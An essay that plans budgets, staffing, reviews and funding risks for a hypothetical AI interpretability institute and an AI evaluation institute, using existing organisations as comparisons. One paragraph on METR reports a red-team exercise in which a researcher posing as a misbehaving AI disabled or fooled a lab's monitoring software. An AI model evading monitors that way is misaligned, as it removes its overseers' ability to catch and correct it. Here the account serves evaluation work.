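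## A worked plan for an interpretability institute and an evaluation institute

Suppose two founders each have $650 million in pledges, the amount Arc started with. One wants to build an interpretability institute and the other an evaluation institute. The numbers for their institutes are illustrative, and a real founder should replace them with her own.

The obvious plan is to open with 200 people, the size of a small campus. If each person costs $500,000 a year, including salary, benefits, office space and support, the staff cost $100 million a year. Computing adds $50 million, and at a total of $150 million a year the pledges last 4.3 years. If each person costs $1 million, the total is $250 million a year and the pledges last 2.6 years. Spending $150 million a year permanently would require an endowment of about $3 billion at a 5 percent draw.

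Neither version leaves enough time to judge the institute and close it decently. If the board of the cheaper version decided to close it after 48 months, it would have about four months of money left, but departing staff should get 18 months. The more expensive version would run out of money after 31 months, so both founders should start much smaller.

### What existing organisations spend

In the cheaper version, each person costs $750,000 a year once computing is included. Four existing organisations offer a rough check on that figure.

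Ai2's spending and headcount are given above. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gets £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, had a budget of about $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala Digital's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff.

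The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By July 2026 it had about 40 staff (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*).

| Organisation | Yearly money | Staff | Rough cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | $145 million (2024) | About 200 (early 2026) | $725,000 |
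| AISI | $89 million | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Under $890,000 |
| METR | $8.2 million (2025) | More than 32 (November 2026) | Under $260,000, but probably misleading |
| LawZero | $20 million (planned in 2025) | 15, rising to about 40 | $730,000, at the midpoint of its headcount |

These are loose checks. Ai2 trains large models, which neither new institute would do. AISI has priority access to government supercomputers that its own budget may not pay for. METR's figure divides a 2025 budget by a later and probably larger staff, and AI companies let METR use their models extensively for free. Still, $750,000 looks realistic, and perhaps generous for an institute that doesn't train models. A founder might face the more expensive version if she tried to get closer to frontier-lab pay. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with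 the labs for staff and that their soaring pay limits its recruiting.

The headcounts are a stronger reason for caution than the costs. LawZero grew from 15 people to 40 in a year and hopes to reach 100 in another year. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research nonprofit, grew from 20 to 28 in 2025 and expected to grow by half in 2026 (LawAI, 2026). An institute that hired 200 people in its first year would be growing far faster than either.

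### Two budgets

Each institute can start with 20 people and double in the second year. After that, their sizes should diverge, because only the evaluation institute is meant to be permanent. The table is based on an assumed $750,000 per person, including computing, and leaves out inflation and investment returns.

| Illustrative plan | Interpretability | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 people, $15 million | 20 people, $15 million |
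| Year 2 | 40 people, $30 million | 40 people, $30 million |
| Year 3 | 80 people, $60 million | 60 people, $45 million |
| Year 4 onwards | 120 people, $90 million a year | 60 people, $45 million a year |
| Runway | 9.1 years | 15.4 years |
| Runway if each person costs $1 million before computing | 6.2 years | 9.7 years |

Each institute should keep 18 months of staff costs in reserve in case it has to close. At full size, this reserve is $90 million for the interpretability institute and $45 million for the evaluation institute, which equals one year of runway for each.

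The evaluation institute would need an endowment of $900 million to stay at 60 people permanently. It would have $515 million left after four years, so it would have to raise another $385 million, which is a lot but far more achievable than $3 billion. If it raised nothing more, it could shrink to 34 people and continue indefinitely by spending 5 percent of its endowment each year. METR does serious work with a staff not much larger than that.

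The donors should also pay the two institutes on different schedules. The interpretability donors could pay $375 million at the start, enough for five years and the reserve, and decide after four years whether to pay the other $275 million. Funders already do this on a smaller scale. UK Research and Innovation, a government research funder, says it is giving two new AI labs about £8 million each and will release the rest of up to £60 million after an assessment. The evaluation donors should pay everything at the start, because a donor who can still withhold $275 million could influence what the institute publishes.

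### The interpretability institute

The institute's first product, due within 12 months, should be a better version of a toolkit that researchers already use to record and change what happens inside open-weight models. The institute needs no company's permission to build it, and can test it on Ai2's small Olmicro models before larger ones. In the second year, four people could make a pilot catalogue of one small model. If outside researchers don't find the entries useful, the institute should drop the idea before hiring a full team.

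In the first year, three labs of four people would look for new methods, a project team of six would build the toolkit, and two people would handle operations. At full size, the 120 staff could be:

- 40 in ten small labs
- 36 in three project teams
- 16 engineers who serve the labs and have no products of their own
- 12 junior researchers in two-year posts
- 16 in operations and security

The interpretability institute needs a lot of freedom to change direction, because nobody knows which approach to interpretability will work. Paul Christiano thinks the Alignment Research Center may learn within a year that its approach has failed. A lab head who learns the same should be able to start on a new question the next week, without a new proposal. Her five-year term should therefore not depend on her topic. That rule would have spared Janelia's mouse researchers a lot of trouble. The director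 should also be able to move people between project teams, but should need a board vote to end their jobs early.

Starting in its third year, the institute can offer joint PhDs with one nearby university. Professors who join can keep their university posts. The institute should publish its tools under licences that let companies use them, and review only the tools aimed at a particular hazard.

### The evaluation institute

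This founder first has to ask why she shouldn't just give the money to METR. Her $650 million is 79 times METR's reported 2025 budget. METR may not want to grow that much, but she could offer it several years of funding before starting a competitor. Coefficient Giving took this approach with Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, giving it $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

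METR also sets a high standard for a new institute. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading his or her notes. An outsider with only paid access to the model could not have learned any of this.

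A new institute might contribute most by running the same tests on every important model, including open-weight ones, and reporting all the results in the same format. Its first report could cover ten models that anyone can download or pay to use, so it wouldn't have to wait for companies to cooperate. Using Inspect and Hawk, the open-source testing software from AISI and METR, could save months. The institute should publish the report within 12 months.

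In the first year, 13 of the 20 staff would run and maintain tests, three would invent new ones in a small lab, two would negotiate with companies and handle security, and two would run operations. At 60 people, the institute could have 30 testers and engineers, two labs of four people each, six people working on company access and security, four junior researchers, and 12 people in operations, law and communications.

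By the end of the second year it needs standing agreements with companies, because an evaluator who negotiates afresh for each model can lose access after a harsh report. An agreement could last three years and include:

- access to new models at least 30 days before release, and to the strongest internal model twice a year
- the right to publish without the company's approval, after a short, fixed period for fixing flaws
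- a ban on storing the test questions or training on them
- a public notice if the company ends the agreement early

The company could still refuse to sign. A private institute lacks the government backing that AISI has, though METR got deep access without it. The institute's best response to a refusal would be to test the company's public models anyway and list the company as having declined.

Outsiders must also be able to see that the evaluation institute is independent. METR once accepted donations from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half its funding. It now accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The evaluation institute's founder should adopt the newer rule. A donor who still works at a frontier lab can fund the interpretability institute instead.

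Free model use is a harder case, because METR accepts it and discloses it. The new institute has enough money to pay for most of its model use, and should do so. It should not count credits as part of its runway. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Credits can't pay salaries, and a company could become less generous after a bad result.

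The evaluation institute should have looser university links. It would appoint its own full-time staff and give professors small grants for test ideas. AISI's Alignment Project, which has £27 million and chose 60 projects in its first round, is a useful model (AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). Even $2 million a year, less than 5 percent of the institute's budget, would pay for several such projects. The institute should publish its methods but keep its current test questions secret.

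### Reviews at 12, 24 and 48 months

| Review | Interpretability institute | Evaluation institute |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | The toolkit is out, and five outside groups are trying it | The first report is out, and an outside team has repeated some of the tests |
| 24 months | Ten outside groups rely on the toolkit, and the catalogue pilot has beaten a simpler method or ended | Three companies have signed access agreements, and a company or government has changed a decision because of a report |
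| 48 months | Outside reviewers apply the deletion test, and donors decide on the last $275 million | Outside reviewers compare its warnings with what happened, and the board decides whether to raise the full endowment |

The interpretability institute's donors need to decide while it still has a year of money in addition to its reserve. Reviews at three and five years would give programmes more time but would come too late for that decision. A programme that misses its targets at both 12 and 24 months should close.

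The 24-month target for the evaluation institute is the easiest to game, since a friendly official can always say that a report was influential. The reviewers should ask to see the plans the official had before reading the report.

### What to copy from the campuses

| Campus feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small labs whose heads still do research | Copy | They can drop a bad idea quickly |
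| Project teams of staff scientists | Copy | Toolkits and tests need years of maintenance |
| A first project with a clear endpoint | Copy | Donors and staff can tell whether it is finished |
| Money for people who have to leave | Copy | Scientists will take more risks if failure doesn't ruin them |
| Arc's Technology Centers | Adapt | Engineers who serve labs shouldn't also have their own products |
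| Eight-year terms | Adapt | Five years is safer, because later recruits could outlast the money |
| Janelia's ban on outside funding | Adapt | Junior leaders need a few outside awards to get their next job |
| Giving products away | Adapt | Live test questions and a few hazardous tools must stay private |
| A purpose-built campus | Drop | Construction takes three to five years, and AI researchers can work in rented offices |
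| Research areas fixed for 15 years | Drop | AI changes too quickly, and Janelia didn't keep to its plan either |
| Medical research status | Drop | AI safety research doesn't qualify |

### Similar institutes launched since 2025

Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026, is the closest match to the interpretability plan. It works on the theory of AI safety and tests its ideas in experiments, partly with AI agents. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, which Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Each of the two founders in this worked plan has four times that amount.

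Resolution aims for 40 to 80 staff after two years, similar to the interpretability plan. A handful of research directors will each choose what to work on, hire their own team and shape its culture. They will share security, which Resolution expects to need before companies let it use unreleased models. Shared security is a better argument for a large organisation than most, because ten small nonprofits could not each afford good security. Like the interpretability institute, Resolution plans to publish openly by default after checking for possible misuse.

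The main differences are in funding and training. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs, and that Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. At $750,000 per person a year, the full grant would support 80 people for 2.7 years, so Resolution will have to raise more money fairly soon. It also doesn't plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and worries that this will reduce opportunities for junior researchers. The interpretability plan gives a tenth of its posts to people who need that mentoring, which will slow its work somewhat.

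LawZero is building an AI system that it hopes will monitor other companies' AI agents and block harmful actions. In September 2026 it secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. It will use the money partly for a Berlin office and its own computing in Canada. Government money makes LawZero less dependent on AI shares, but future governments may have other priorities. LawZero also hopes to develop products it can sell. Selling products could suit an interpretability institute, but an evaluation institute that sold a safety product would profit from finding other companies' models unsafe.

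The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is another new nonprofit, founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields. It wants to define safety precisely and then design systems that provably have it, and argues that testing can't show that important kinds of failure are absent. This is true, and a good reason to fund theory as well as evaluation. But governments have to make decisions about models that exist now, and much of the evidence they have about those models comes from testing.

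### If the donated shares lose half their value

Suppose the donors pay in AI company shares, and the price halves before either institute has sold any. Each would then have $325 million. An institute that had opened with 200 people would have money for only 2.2 years.

The interpretability institute would last 5.4 years if it kept hiring as planned, or 6.7 if it stopped at 80 people. It should stop at 80, even though it would lose several planned labs and probably the catalogue. The catalogue would be cut before the toolkit because outside researchers would already be relying on the toolkit. The evaluation institute would last 8.2 years at its planned size. If it stopped growing at about 20 people, it could run permanently on a 5 percent draw, but it would have to test fewer models.

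The payment plan prevents most of this damage. If the interpretability institute had sold its first $375 million of shares as soon as they arrived, the fall would affect only the $275 million still to come. Its runway would drop from 9.1 years to 7.5, and its first five years would go ahead as planned. The evaluation institute would lose nothing because it would already have sold all its shares.

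Neither founder should count on another donor to replace the lost money. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that forecast depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on what frontier AI companies are worth. If those companies' values crash, the donors who might rescue an institute could lose money too.

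### If a company hires the core team

Suppose that halfway through the third year a company hires 12 of the interpretability institute's 80 people: eight from the toolkit team and one whole lab. Leaving their posts empty for a year would save $9 million and add about five weeks to the institute's runway. A funder who looked only at the accounts would think the institute was better off.

Development of the toolkit would probably be delayed by a year, assuming six months to hire replacements and six for them to learn the code. New kinds of model would come out in the meantime, and some users would switch to other software. The remaining labs could carry on, which is an advantage of having many small groups with separate projects.

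Losing ten of the evaluation institute's 60 people would add two months to its runway but could do more harm. If the leavers knew the secret test questions, the institute would have to replace those questions before testing their new employer's next model. No one person should therefore have access to all the questions. Readers might also wonder whether the leavers had gone easy on that company while applying for jobs there, so anyone who starts talking to a company about a job should have to tell the director and stop testing its models at once.

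Higher pay would help a little. Giving 20 key people in the interpretability institute an extra $500,000 a year each from the fifth year would cost $10 million a year and shorten the runway by about six months. The extra pay still wouldn't match the shares a frontier lab offers. Resolution, which pays well above nonprofit norms, admits that it can't match those shares either.

Institutes can lose staff to other research organisations as well as to companies. Resolution's founders came from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a smaller research group, and Geoffrey Irving, who leads its research, was AISI's chief scientist. AISI lost these people despite having £66 million a year and a government's backing. The two institutes' founders would be doing the same to other organisations when they hired lab heads, so before making an offer they should ask what work would stop if that person left.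 At their own institutes, at least two people should know how to run each important test and maintain each part of the toolkit. Staff should write down the procedures in the first year, while the people who invented them are still there.
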